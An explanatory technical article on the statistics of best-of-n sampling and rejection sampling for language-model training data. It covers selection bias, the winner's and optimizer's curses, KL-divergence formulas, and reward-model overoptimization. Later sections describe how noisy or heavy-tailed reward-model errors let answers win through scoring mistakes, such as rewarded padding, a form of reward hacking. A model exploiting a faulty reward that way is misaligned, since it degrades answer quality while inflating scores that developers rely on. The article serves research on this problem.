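# Selection bias in training data chosen by best-of-n sampling

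## How best-of-n training data is made and where bias enters

In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n answers to the same prompt and a scoring rule picks the answer with the highest score. To make training data, developers collect the winning answers to many prompts, discard those that fail some check, and train the model on the rest. The method is cheap because nobody has to write the answers by hand. Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lists several systems that used the method, including WebGPT (a 2021 OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web), an early Anthropic assistant and Meta's Llama 2 chat models. He adds that developers have documented the method poorly and that it has no standard implementation.

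The model generated every answer in a best-of-n dataset, but the dataset is not a representative sample of the model's output. Preferring some answers to others changes the averages, the mix of prompts and sometimes the patterns within the data. Statisticians have studied such changes as selection bias for most of a century, and much of what they found applies here.

### From prompt to training example

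A prompt is the text that the model receives, such as a question, an instruction or a programming task. To sample an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats until the answer ends. Ten answers sampled from the same prompt will usually all be different, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary.

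The developer first chooses prompts, often reusing those from an earlier stage of training, although Lambert warns that this can cause some overfitting. For each prompt, the developer samples n answers and scores each one. The score may come from a test suite that runs a program, from a second language model acting as judge, or from a reward model, which is trained to predict how good people would find an answer. As *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes, people compare two answers to a prompt and mark the one they prefer, and once there are enough of these judgements to train the reward model, it can score answers without them. The score is only an estimate of an answer's true quality, which is what the developer cares about.

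Lambert gives a small example with five prompts and four answers to each. These are the scores:

| Prompt | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Keeping the best answer to each prompt leaves five answers with an average score of 0.76, against 0.51 for all twenty. Lambert also describes a variant that keeps the five highest scores in the whole table, regardless of prompt. This raises the average slightly, to 0.78, but it selects two answers to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5, so one of the five prompts is missing from the data.

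Developers often add a filter, a pass-or-fail check that removes answers or whole prompts. It might test whether the final number in a mathematics answer is right, or whether a program runs. A prompt's pass rate is the probability that one sampled answer to it passes. Suppose prompt 2 in the table asks for a short program, and answer 2, which scores 0.8, crashes. If the developer removes failing answers before choosing (filter then choose), answer 3 is chosen instead, with a score of 0.6, provided it runs. If the developer chooses first and checks afterwards (choose then filter), prompt 2 is dropped from the training data.

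The last step is fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a new and usually smaller set of examples. It adjusts the model's parameters to make each kept answer more probable when its prompt appears. The calculation is the same as in ordinary training on answers that people wrote. It doesn't use the winning score or the three losing answers, so an answer that won narrowly counts as much as one that won by a wide margin.

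The usual measure of how far these steps have moved the answers is KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the same set of possible answers. If P is the new distribution and Q is the old one, the KL divergence is the average of log(P(y)/Q(y)) over answers y drawn from P. The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is how many times more probable an answer has become. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A filter that half of a prompt's answers pass makes each surviving answer twice as probable, so it moves the distribution by log 2, about 0.69 nats. KL divergence doesn't measure whether the answers got better.

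### Answering with the best of n, and training on it

A developer can also use the same sampling and scoring without training the model, by generating n answers to a user's question and showing the user the best one. Lambert reserves the name best-of-n for this use and notes that related techniques power the more expensive "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query. Because the model doesn't change, the developer has to generate n answers every time.

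Training on the winning answers moves the extra sampling from deployment to training. The developer generates n answers once per training prompt, and the fine-tuned model then gives a single answer that should resemble a winner. Because the selection now shapes the model's parameters, it affects replies to prompts that nobody scored and is harder to undo. If the reward model turns out to favor long answers, a developer who only uses best-of-n to choose replies can replace the reward model, but one who has trained on its choices has a model that tends to write long answers.

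A less obvious difference is in the prompts. Users choose the prompts a deployed model receives and expect a reply to each one, even when all n candidates are poor. People building a training set can drop a prompt that has no acceptable answer, and the finished dataset contains no record of it.

### Two meanings of rejection sampling

Language-model developers call the data-making procedure rejection sampling, a term from statistics, where it has a stricter meaning. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* traces the idea to John von Neumann in 1951. For example, to get points spread evenly over a disc when one can only produce points spread evenly over a square containing it, one draws points in the square and discards those outside the disc. The remaining points are distributed exactly evenly over the disc. In general, one specifies the target distribution in advance, draws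 from an easier one, and accepts each draw with a probability chosen so that the accepted draws follow the target.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a strict version for language models. The method starts from a model already tuned on a stand-in for the reward its developers want. It accepts each sampled answer with a probability computed from how likely that model was to produce it, and the paper proves that the accepted answers follow the intended distribution exactly. In some of the paper's examples, however, the method would need a prohibitive number of draws for each answer it accepts.

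Common usage of "rejection sampling" drops the guarantee. *RSRCC* (2026), which builds a benchmark of captions describing changes in satellite images, samples several captions, scores them, and keeps either the highest or everything above a threshold. It describes this as rejection sampling from a distribution weighted by preference, but presents the step as an approximation. In the statistical method, whether a draw is kept depends only on that draw and random chance. Best-of-n compares each answer with the others sampled for the same prompt, so an answer scoring 0.7 wins for prompt 1 in the table above and loses for prompt 3. Lambert says that the target in the language-model version is "high-quality completions", but nobody has specified that as a distribution, so nobody can check whether the kept data matches it. The only way to learn the distribution of the kept data is to work out what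 the selection rule does.

### Selection bias and three classical results

Selection bias is the difference that a selection rule creates between a sample and the population it came from. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) mentions an everyday case, an online shop that lets a merchant pick which customer reviews buyers see. Even if every review is genuine, a buyer learns less from three glowing ones than usual, because the merchant may have chosen them from forty. Epidemiologists define the term more narrowly. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) uses it for distortions in the relation between an exposure and an outcome that arise when researchers look only at cases sharing a common effect of the two, or of their causes. Both senses matter for training data, since selection can change an average as well as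 the relation between two properties.

Economists encountered this problem with wages, which they can observe only for people who have jobs. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977; published in *Econometrica* in 1979) showed that a regression fitted to working women mixes what determines wages with what determines who works, so having children may appear to lower a woman's wage when it affects only whether she takes a job. The paper also distinguished censored samples, from which an analyst can still estimate each case's chance of inclusion, from truncated samples, from which they can't. A developer who logs every failed answer has a censored sample, but deleting the failures truncates it, and the developer can then no longer tell from the sample whether a surviving prompt was easy or whether the model got it right once in sixty-four attempts.

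In 1946 the physician and statistician Joseph Berkson pointed out that two diseases unrelated in the general population can become associated among hospital patients (Snoep, Morabia and colleagues, 2014, *A structural approach to Berkson's fallacy*). Either disease can put a person in hospital, so a patient who lacks one is more likely than the average person to have the other. Berkson's paradox can also arise in best-of-n sampling when a reward model gives credit for both correctness and neat layout. Even if the two are unrelated across all of a model's answers, they will tend to be negatively correlated among the winning answers, because an untidy answer needed some other strength to win. *Beyond Berkson* (Peijnenburg, 2025) shows that, in the disease example, adding a third disease can turn the negative correlation positive.

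Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, first described the winner's curse in 1971. They argued that the company that wins a drilling lease tends to be the one whose experts overestimated the oil, even when the experts' estimates are right on average. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, reports a classroom version in which business students bid for jars worth $8 each. Their guesses averaged $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) finds the same bias without an auction, when a researcher picks the best-performing policy in a randomised trial and then reports its estimated effect in the conventional way. Similarly, when a developer keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, that answer's score tends to overstate its quality.

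### Where bias enters

Best-of-n selection affects which answer is kept for each prompt, which prompts keep any answer, and how a winning answer's score relates to its quality.

The choice of answer is the most visible of these, and sometimes it accounts for nearly all of the effect. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) trained a recommender system on pieces of reasoning that it scored by how much they helped the prediction. Its filter kept only training cases with at least one helpful piece among the candidates, which removed just 2.4, 3.2 and 2.4 per cent of cases in the three datasets. Filtering alone brought little improvement. Choosing the best candidate within each case produced most of the improvement, and it tended to help less where the candidates had similar scores, as one would expect if selection depends on variation among the answers.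 The filter was lax, though, and a stricter one would have changed how much each step contributed.

Prompts can be selected just as deliberately. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), which trains models for robots and similar systems, samples several answers to each prompt and sorts the prompts by how many answers are correct. It keeps prompts with a mixture of right and wrong answers, keeps a limited number of those the model always gets right, and discards those the model never gets right, partly to keep tasks far beyond the model's present ability out of early training. The reasons are sensible, but the resulting mix of prompts depends on which model did the sampling and how many attempts it had. A stronger model, or the same model with more attempts, would have solved some of the discarded prompts, and they would have been kept. As in Heckman's problem, results on the remaining prompts are a poor guide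 to results on the discarded ones.

The gap between score and quality is harder to see, because nothing is missing from the data. When scores contain error, the highest of n scores tends to belong to an answer that was scored too high. That answer may still be better than a typical one. Thaler distinguishes bidders who lose money from bidders who profit less than they expected, and the developer is often in the second position. A developer who judges the dataset by its average winning score will overestimate its quality. The dataset also accumulates features that the reward model wrongly rewards, and fine-tuning then teaches them.

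Best-of-n sampling is meant to move the data towards better answers, and the developer may also intend to leave out hopeless prompts. Selection can even make evidence more informative. Di Tillio and colleagues compare an evaluator who sees one random observation with an evaluator who sees the highest of several and knows it. The second evaluator makes better decisions if the noise is normally distributed, but worse ones if it follows an exponential distribution, which has a heavier upper tail. We can therefore conclude little from the fact that a dataset was selected without knowing which parts of the shift the developer intended and which were side effects.

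A control model trained on randomly chosen answers can partly test whether selection improved the data. The code that accompanies Lambert's chapter fine-tunes one model on the highest-scoring answers to a set of school mathematics problems and a control on answers picked at random from the same pool, then compares how many final answers each gets exactly right. Both runs use one answer per prompt, which keeps the prompts the same, so a difference between the models comes from the choice of answers. If the first model is no more accurate than the control, selection has changed the data without making it better for accuracy. If it is more accurate, some of the change was useful, though accuracy alone doesn't show what else the selected answers had in common.

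## One prompt and an exact score: the distribution of the best of n

The simplest case has a single prompt and a score that equals true quality. No prompt can drop out of the data, and no answer can win through a scoring error, so any difference between the winners and the model's ordinary answers comes from choosing among candidates. If the developer also samples the n answers independently from the same model with the same settings, a short calculation gives the distribution of the winner.

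### From ordinary answers to winners

Let F(s) be the share of the model's answers to the prompt that score at most s. The highest of n scores is at most s exactly when all n scores are. Because the draws are independent, this happens with probability F(s)^n. If 90 per cent of answers score below 0.8, a single answer has a 10 per cent chance of reaching 0.8, and the best of ten has a 65 per cent chance, since 0.9^10 is about 0.35.

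The calculation becomes more general if we replace each score by its quantile u, the share of the model's answers that score no higher. If the scores are continuous, the quantiles of ordinary answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The highest of n quantiles is at most u with probability u^n, so selection multiplies the frequency of answers at quantile u by the derivative, n·u^(n−1). With n = 4, answers at the very top become four times as common, answers at the median become half as common, and answers at the 10th percentile become 1/250 as common. Only answers above the 63rd percentile become more common. This threshold rises to the 83rd percentile with n = 16 and the 95th with n = 100.

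Averaging u with these weights gives the winner's mean quantile, n/(n+1), which is 0.8 for the best of four. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) get the same number in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* by imagining one extra answer. All n+1 answers are equally likely to be the best, so the extra one beats the other n with probability 1/(n+1), and the winner of those n beats it with probability n/(n+1). The winner's mean quantile is therefore also its win rate against one extra answer.

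None of this depends on the units of the score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) points out that best-of-n is invariant to monotonic transformations, so a developer who takes the logarithm of every score still picks the same winners.

A language model's answers are discrete, with a definite probability for each possible text. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n returns an answer y with probability F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n, where F(y) is the probability that a fresh answer scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The first term is the probability that none of the n answers scores higher than y. Subtracting the second removes the cases in which all n answers score lower than y, so y was not among them. Their proof assumes a finite number of possible answers, each with a different score.

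Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. The best of four is the worst answer 0.8 per cent of the time, the middle answer 64.8 per cent and the best answer 34.4 per cent. The middle answer is therefore slightly more common than its original 60 per cent. With n = 10 it drops to 34.9 per cent, and the best answer rises to 65.1 per cent. A small n can thus make a mediocre answer more common even when a larger n would make it rarer. With n = 4 the best answer becomes 3.4 times as common, rather than four times, because the model sometimes produces it more than once in the same batch.

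When several answers share a score, the same expression gives the probability that the winner comes from the tied group. If the developer breaks ties at random, the answers within the group keep their relative frequencies. If a test suite reports only pass or fail, and each sampled program passes with probability p, the winner passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, and best-of-n doesn't distinguish among the passing programs.

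### How far the winning score moves

Converting quantiles back into scores requires knowing the shape of the score distribution. The usual benchmark is the normal distribution, but no closed formula gives its expected maximum for every n. *Optimizing for Rotisserie Fantasy Basketball* (2025) uses Teichroew's 1956 tables for n up to 20 to estimate the best total among a manager's rivals. Exact expressions exist for very small samples. *Mean Width of a Regular Simplex* (2011) gives the expected gap between the highest and lowest of four normal draws as 2.058 standard deviations, so by symmetry the expected highest draw is 1.029 standard deviations above the mean. For larger n, the expected maximum can be computed by numerical integration.

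Scores in the table below are in standard deviations above the mean score of a single answer. The last two columns show the same calculation for scores spread evenly over a fixed range (uniform) and for scores with a long upper tail (exponential).

| n | Winner's mean quantile | Expected highest score, normal | Standard deviation of highest score, normal | Expected highest score, uniform | Expected highest score, exponential |
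|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 1.42 | 1.93 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.77 | 0.54 | 1.53 | 2.38 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 1.70 | 4.19 |

At n = 4, selection adds about one standard deviation in all three columns, so the shape of the distribution hardly matters. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four answers each, scores have a standard deviation of about 0.22 around their prompt's mean. Choosing the best of four should therefore raise the average by about 0.22, which is roughly in line with the actual increase of 0.25. By n = 100 the shape matters a lot, because the result depends on how far the upper tail extends, and a developer who has seen only a few answers per prompt knows little about the tail.

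For normal scores, the gain slows down quickly as n grows. *Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders* (2022), a paper on a different problem, derives an approximation for the expected maximum when n is large: √(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π)/(2√(2 log n)) + 0.577/√(2 log n). At n = 100 this gives 2.56, close to the true 2.51, whereas the leading term alone gives 3.03. Going from 10 answers to 100 requires ninety more answers per prompt and adds just under one standard deviation. To double the gain at n = 100, the developer would need roughly two million answers per prompt.

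When scores are normally distributed, the winners' scores also vary less than those of ordinary answers. The standard deviation of the highest score falls by more than half between n = 1 and n = 100, and for large n it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(log n). It also shrinks for other distributions with light upper tails, but with exponential scores it rises from 1 towards 1.28 as n grows.

### Traits that move with the score

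Selection also changes unscored traits that are correlated with the score. Suppose an answer's length and score are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Length is then a linear function of the score plus random variation independent of the score, and selecting on the score doesn't change the distribution of that variation. If the winning score is on average m standard deviations above the mean score, the winners' average length is therefore ρ·m standard deviations above the mean length.

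Suppose answers average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50, and length has a correlation of 0.4 with the score. The best of 4 answers will average about 221 words, the best of 16 about 235, and the best of 100 about 250. The change is easy to miss in individual answers because their lengths still vary almost as much. With n = 16, the standard deviation falls only from 50 words to 47. A link between length and score is plausible. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its trained models wrote longer summaries than the human-written references because the people comparing summaries preferred longer ones.

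Only the correlation among answers to the same prompt matters. Across a whole dataset, long answers might score poorly because hard prompts need long answers. Best-of-n never compares answers to different prompts, so this pattern doesn't affect which answer it selects. A developer who uses a dataset-wide correlation to check for side effects could get even their direction wrong.

The rule also fails when the relation between the trait and the score isn't linear. For instance, very good and very bad answers might both use unusual methods, while middling answers use the standard one. Unusualness would then have no correlation with the score, but it would be more common among the winners, which come mainly from the upper end. If scores are normally distributed and we measure unusualness as the squared distance from the mean score, in standard deviations, it averages 1 among unselected answers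 and about 3.4 among the best of sixteen. In general, the trait's average among winners is its average at each score quantile u, weighted by n·u^(n−1) and integrated over u from 0 to 1.

### The KL formula and its correction

KL divergence is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection changes an answer's probability. For continuous scores the factor is n·u^(n−1), where u is the probability that a random answer to the same prompt scores lower. Its logarithm is log n + (n−1)·log u. Among winners log u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. This depends only on n, so it is the same for every prompt, whatever the distribution of scores.

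*Learning to summarize from human feedback* treated this formula as exact when comparing best-of-n with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. At equal average reward, people judged the two methods' summaries similar in quality, but PPO had moved further from the original model. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* explained that the formula gives a value close to log n because taking the best of n is roughly like sampling from the top 1/n of the distribution, which would give exactly log n. Because the logarithm grows slowly, a developer would need about 60,000 answers per prompt to reach a distance of 10 nats, which OpenAI had reached with reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization. Beirami and colleagues name four later papers that also relied on the formula.

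OpenAI attached the condition that the distribution have "no point masses", meaning that no single outcome has a probability above zero. Strictly, a language model never meets this condition. Beirami and colleagues use a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other, to show how large the formula's error can be. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the better answer's probability can at most double, from a half to one, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, while the value given by the formula keeps growing.

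| n | log n − (n−1)/n, in nats | Exact KL divergence with two equally likely answers, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.69 |

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the original distribution, for every prompt and every n. Divide a line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible answer, arranged from worst to best, with each segment as long as its answer's probability. Sampling an answer is then the same as picking a uniformly random point on the line and taking the answer whose segment contains it. Best-of-n picks n points and keeps the one furthest to the right. The formula gives the exact KL divergence of that point's distribution from the uniform distribution. Keeping only the answer discards the point's position within its segment,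 and discarding information cannot increase a KL divergence.

The proof also shows that the error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two sampled answers are identical. Since n answers form n(n−1)/2 pairs, this is four times the expected number of duplicate pairs in a batch. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, so the formula is accurate when n²δ is far below 1. With sixteen answers and no answer likelier than one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats. Long essays and programs will usually meet this condition, but short factual answers may not. When Beirami and colleagues tried "What is the capital of France?" on Google's Gemma 9B model, the formula was already loose at around twenty answers. If n times the probability of the highest-scoring answer is large, the error is at least about the logarithm of that product, so it grows without limit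 as n increases.

Tied scores cause the same problem even when no two answers are identical. Suppose a test suite scores programs only as pass or fail, half of the sampled programs pass, and the developer breaks ties at random. Selection changes the proportion of passing programs but not the distribution within each group. The KL divergence is then exactly that of the two-answer example, even if the model can generate millions of different programs. A developer deciding whether the formula applies should therefore count tied scores as well as repeated texts.

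Where the formula doesn't apply, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate based on ε, the original model's probability of producing the winning answer. When nε is small, their estimate agrees with the formula, and when nε is large, it approaches log(1/ε), the most that the answer's log-probability can have risen. They conjecture that on average the estimate never falls below the true value. They haven't proved this, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests support it. The estimate can be erratic when a rare, high-scoring answer appears in only some batches.

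### How good a trade best-of-n makes

A developer usually wants better answers without changing the model more than necessary. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which distribution has the highest win rate against the original model for a given KL divergence from it. The optimum multiplies the frequency of answers at quantile u by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where c sets how far the distribution moves. Best-of-n uses the factor n·u^(n−1), and its win rate is always less than one percentage point below the optimum at the same KL divergence.

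The gap in win rate is widest at n = 2. Best-of-2 wins 66.7 per cent of comparisons at a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, and the optimal distribution wins about 67.6 per cent at the same divergence. The optimal distribution keeps the very worst answers at about a quarter of their original frequency, while best-of-2 almost eliminates them, and it multiplies the frequency of the very best by about 2.5 instead of 2. As n grows, almost all winners come from quantiles close to 1, where u^(n−1) is nearly equal to e^(−(n−1)(1−u)), so the two distributions have nearly the same shape.

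Best-of-n comes close to the highest win rate possible for a given KL divergence, but another rule can win more often with the same average number of generated answers. Beirami and colleagues analyze a rule in which the developer keeps sampling until an answer reaches a fixed threshold. If a share w of answers reach it, the KL divergence is log(1/w) and the win rate is 1 − w/2. At 0.64 nats, the divergence of best-of-4, the threshold rule accepts the top 53 per cent of answers and wins 74 per cent of comparisons, against 80 for best-of-4. It wins fewer because it treats barely acceptable and excellent answers alike. With a threshold that takes four draws on average, it accepts the top quarter of answers and wins 87.5 per cent, but the divergence rises to 1.39 nats.

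Gui and colleagues assume that scores are continuous and that no two answers share one. In an appendix, they show that the resulting error is small when every answer is improbable, a condition that excludes short factual replies and pass-or-fail scores. They also assume that the score used for selection is the one that determines which answer wins, so their result applies only when that score is exact.

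Gui and colleagues' choice of win rate as the goal also matters, because a win rate counts a slightly better answer as much as a far better one. They accept that this is the wrong aim when scores have an absolute scale. If the developer wants the highest average score for a given KL divergence, the optimal factor depends on the exponential of the score itself, and a few outstanding answers would receive much more weight than they would from their rank alone.

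KL divergence is also a crude measure of unwanted change. In experiments by Gui and colleagues, models' average answer lengths differed widely in ways that the estimated KL divergence didn't reflect. In their dialogue task, best-of-8 sampling raised the win rate with little effect on length, which suggests that score and length had little correlation. If a different reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.4 with length, best-of-8 sampling would produce the same KL divergence but lengthen the answers by more than half a standard deviation.

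### Recovering the ordinary answers from the winners

Someone who has only the winning answers may want to know how the model normally behaves, such as how often it makes a certain mistake. Selection multiplied each answer's frequency by n·u^(n−1), so a natural correction is to weight each winner by 1/(n·u^(n−1)). Averages computed with these weights are correct in expectation, because selection makes poor answers rare but doesn't rule them out.

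The weights have infinite variance when n is 2 or more. The average squared weight among winners is the integral of u^(1−n) from 0 to 1, divided by n. For n = 1 this equals 1, since nothing was selected. For n = 2 the integrand is 1/u, whose integral is already infinite, and for larger n the integral diverges faster. The weighted average still approaches the right value as the dataset grows, but the usual standard errors no longer describe how far off it may be.

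In a dataset of 10,000 winners, each the best of four, about one should come from the bottom tenth of the model's answers, because such an answer wins only if all four candidates come from the bottom tenth, a 1 in 10,000 chance. That answer gets a weight of at least 250, to represent the thousand that an ordinary sample of the same size would include. More than a third of these datasets contain none, and no choice of weights can make up for the missing answers, so an estimate of how often the model makes serious mistakes will be too low. When one does appear, the estimate can be far too high. With n = 16, the lowest of 10,000 winners is typically at about the 56th percentile of the model's answers, and with n = 100 it is at about the 91st.

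Because a model has finitely many possible answers, the variance is always finite. For a model with a million equally likely answers, the average squared weight is about 8 under best-of-2, which reduces precision considerably but leaves the method usable. Under best-of-4, it exceeds a trillion. Capping the largest weights would make the estimate more stable, but it would do so by shrinking the contribution of the poor answers, which restores part of the bias the weights were meant to remove.

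A more basic obstacle is that the weight depends on u, the winner's position among all the answers the model could have given, and u can't be determined from the winning score alone. A score of 0.8 may be exceptional for one prompt and ordinary for another. The winner's rank within the batch doesn't help either, since every winner ranks first. Estimating u requires the scores of the losing answers, but a developer who has kept those answers and their scores doesn't need to reweight, because a plain average over all n answers already describes the model's ordinary behavior.

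A developer who has stored every answer can also estimate what other values of n would have produced. OpenAI describes an estimator that considers every subset of n answers from the stored batch and weights each answer by how often it has the highest score in a subset. With sixteen stored answers and n = 4, the best answer has the highest score in 25 per cent of the subsets, the second-best in 20 per cent and the third-best in about 16 per cent, while the bottom three never do. The developer can repeat this for any n up to sixteen without generating more answers.

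## An imperfect score: why the winner is worse than it looks

Real scores contain mistakes, unlike the exact score assumed so far. A reward model may overrate a confident tone, and a judge model may miss a wrong step in a proof. Most winners are chosen partly for their quality and partly because of such mistakes.

### Quality plus error

An answer's score is S = Q + E, where Q is its true quality and E is the error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed among the answers to one prompt, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of sixteen normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is about 2.50. Because quality and error have the same distribution, each makes up half of any given score on average. The winner's expected true quality is therefore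 about 1.25, and its score overstates that quality by about 1.25 on average.

With an exact score, the winner's expected quality would have been 1.77, and six answers would have been enough to reach 1.25.

Some winners are also worse than the model's average answer. With equal variances, the chance that an answer with score S has below-average quality equals the chance that a fresh answer would score above S. For the winner of n answers, that chance averages 1/(n+1), so one winner in seventeen is below average when n = 16. With an exact score, this would happen only if all sixteen answers were below average, about once in 65,000 prompts. By symmetry, the reward model overrated sixteen of every seventeen winners.

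If the variances differ, the share of a score's distance above the mean that reflects real quality is r = Var(Q)/(Var(Q) + Var(E)), which statisticians call the reliability of the score. In the table, n is 16 and the standard deviation of quality is 1 throughout.

| Standard deviation of error | Reliability | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
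| 0 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

The worst dataset has the highest scores, so a developer who compared these four reward models by the average score of their winners would choose the noisiest one.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyzes a close relative of the winner's curse in business decisions, where an executive takes the option with the highest estimated value. The chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth nothing and the estimates are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 on average, which is the expected highest of three draws.

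*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winner's score is at least as high as that of the truly best answer, and its quality is at most as high, so its overstatement (score minus quality) is at least as large. Which answer is truly best doesn't depend on the errors, so if the scores are unbiased, the best answer's overstatement averages zero and the winner's must average zero or more. The proof doesn't need normal distributions or independent errors.

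An unbiased score is right on average for answers of a given quality, but the developer knows the score and wants to infer the quality. In the example with equal variances, answers that score 2.50 have an average quality of only 1.25, because answers of middling quality are far more common and random error raises some of their scores to 2.50. The average is the same even when only one answer was sampled. A larger n makes scores this high more common among the kept answers.

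The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler also considered three options worth −1, 0 and 1, again with estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate belongs to the best option 73 per cent of the time and overstates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22, but Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007 after finding an error in their simulation, and the corrected figures are larger for nearly every gap between the options. In best-of-n data, the curse is therefore worst for prompts where all the answers are about equally good, because choosing among them selects only for error.

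Errors that the answers share do less harm. Smith and Winkler point out that estimates often share elements, such as the amount of oil in a field that a company could develop in several ways. A reward model might similarly overrate every answer about a certain topic by the same amount, which doesn't affect which of the n answers wins. If half of the error variance in the example is common to all answers to a prompt, the winner's expected quality rises from 1.25 to 1.44 and the overstatement falls to 0.72. A reward model's accuracy across a whole dataset is therefore a poor guide to how well it picks among answers to the same prompt.

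### How the tail of the errors changes the result

With normal errors that are independent of quality, a larger n always raises the winner's expected quality. In the example with equal variances, that quality is 0.73 at n = 4, 1.25 at n = 16 and 1.77 at n = 100, and the overstatement rises just as fast.

The result is different if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that errors exceed x with probability 1/x² for large x, while quality is still normally distributed. Among 10,000 answers, the largest error is typically around 100, but the highest quality is only about 4. The winner is then almost always the answer with the largest error, and because error is independent of quality, that answer is on average no better than a random one. As n grows, the winner's expected quality first rises and then falls back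 towards the model's ordinary average.

Exponentially distributed errors are the borderline case. If they have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's expected quality keeps rising with n but never exceeds 1. Once n is large enough, further increases in the winner's score are almost entirely error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from the original in KL divergence, hoping to limit the damage from a faulty reward model. The paper shows that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the optimal model reach arbitrarily high true quality, but if they are heavy-tailed, some models earn arbitrarily high scores while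 being no better than the original.

The KL penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose that training raises the probability of answers that score 10,000 to 0.01 and changes nothing else, which raises the average score by about 100. If scores exceed x with probability 1/x², the original model produced such answers about once in 100 million attempts, and the KL divergence from the original model is only 0.13 nats, less than for best-of-2 sampling. If scores exceed x with probability e^(−x), the same change produces a divergence of about 100 nats.

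These theorems concern models trained with a KL penalty. Best-of-n sampling can't concentrate on one rare kind of answer in this way, because it multiplies an answer's probability by at most n. Its gain still disappears under heavy-tailed errors for the reason given above, but only as n becomes large.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. The winner's quality can still fall as n increases, because the tail determines what happens as n grows without limit, and developers use a finite n. Suppose a reward model scores 99 per cent of answers exactly but gives the other 1 per cent, which are of ordinary quality, huge and widely varying scores. Whenever a batch contains any of these answers, one of them wins. The winner's expected quality is 0.99 at n = 4 and 1.50 at n = 16. It peaks at about 1.53 a little above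 n = 20, then falls to 0.92 at n = 100 and 0.02 at n = 500. The decline would be the same if the errors had a firm upper limit, which would make them light-tailed.

Whether the errors are independent of quality also matters. A reward model might give higher scores for padding that makes answers worse, and so overrate poor answers the most. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with quality, higher-scoring answers are worse on average, and every increase in n lowers the average quality of the data.

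### Measuring where quality peaks

To find out what happens with real reward models, researchers need to know the true quality of very large numbers of answers, and asking people would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, then selected answers by the proxies' scores. Their best-of-n experiments used up to about 60,000 answers per prompt.

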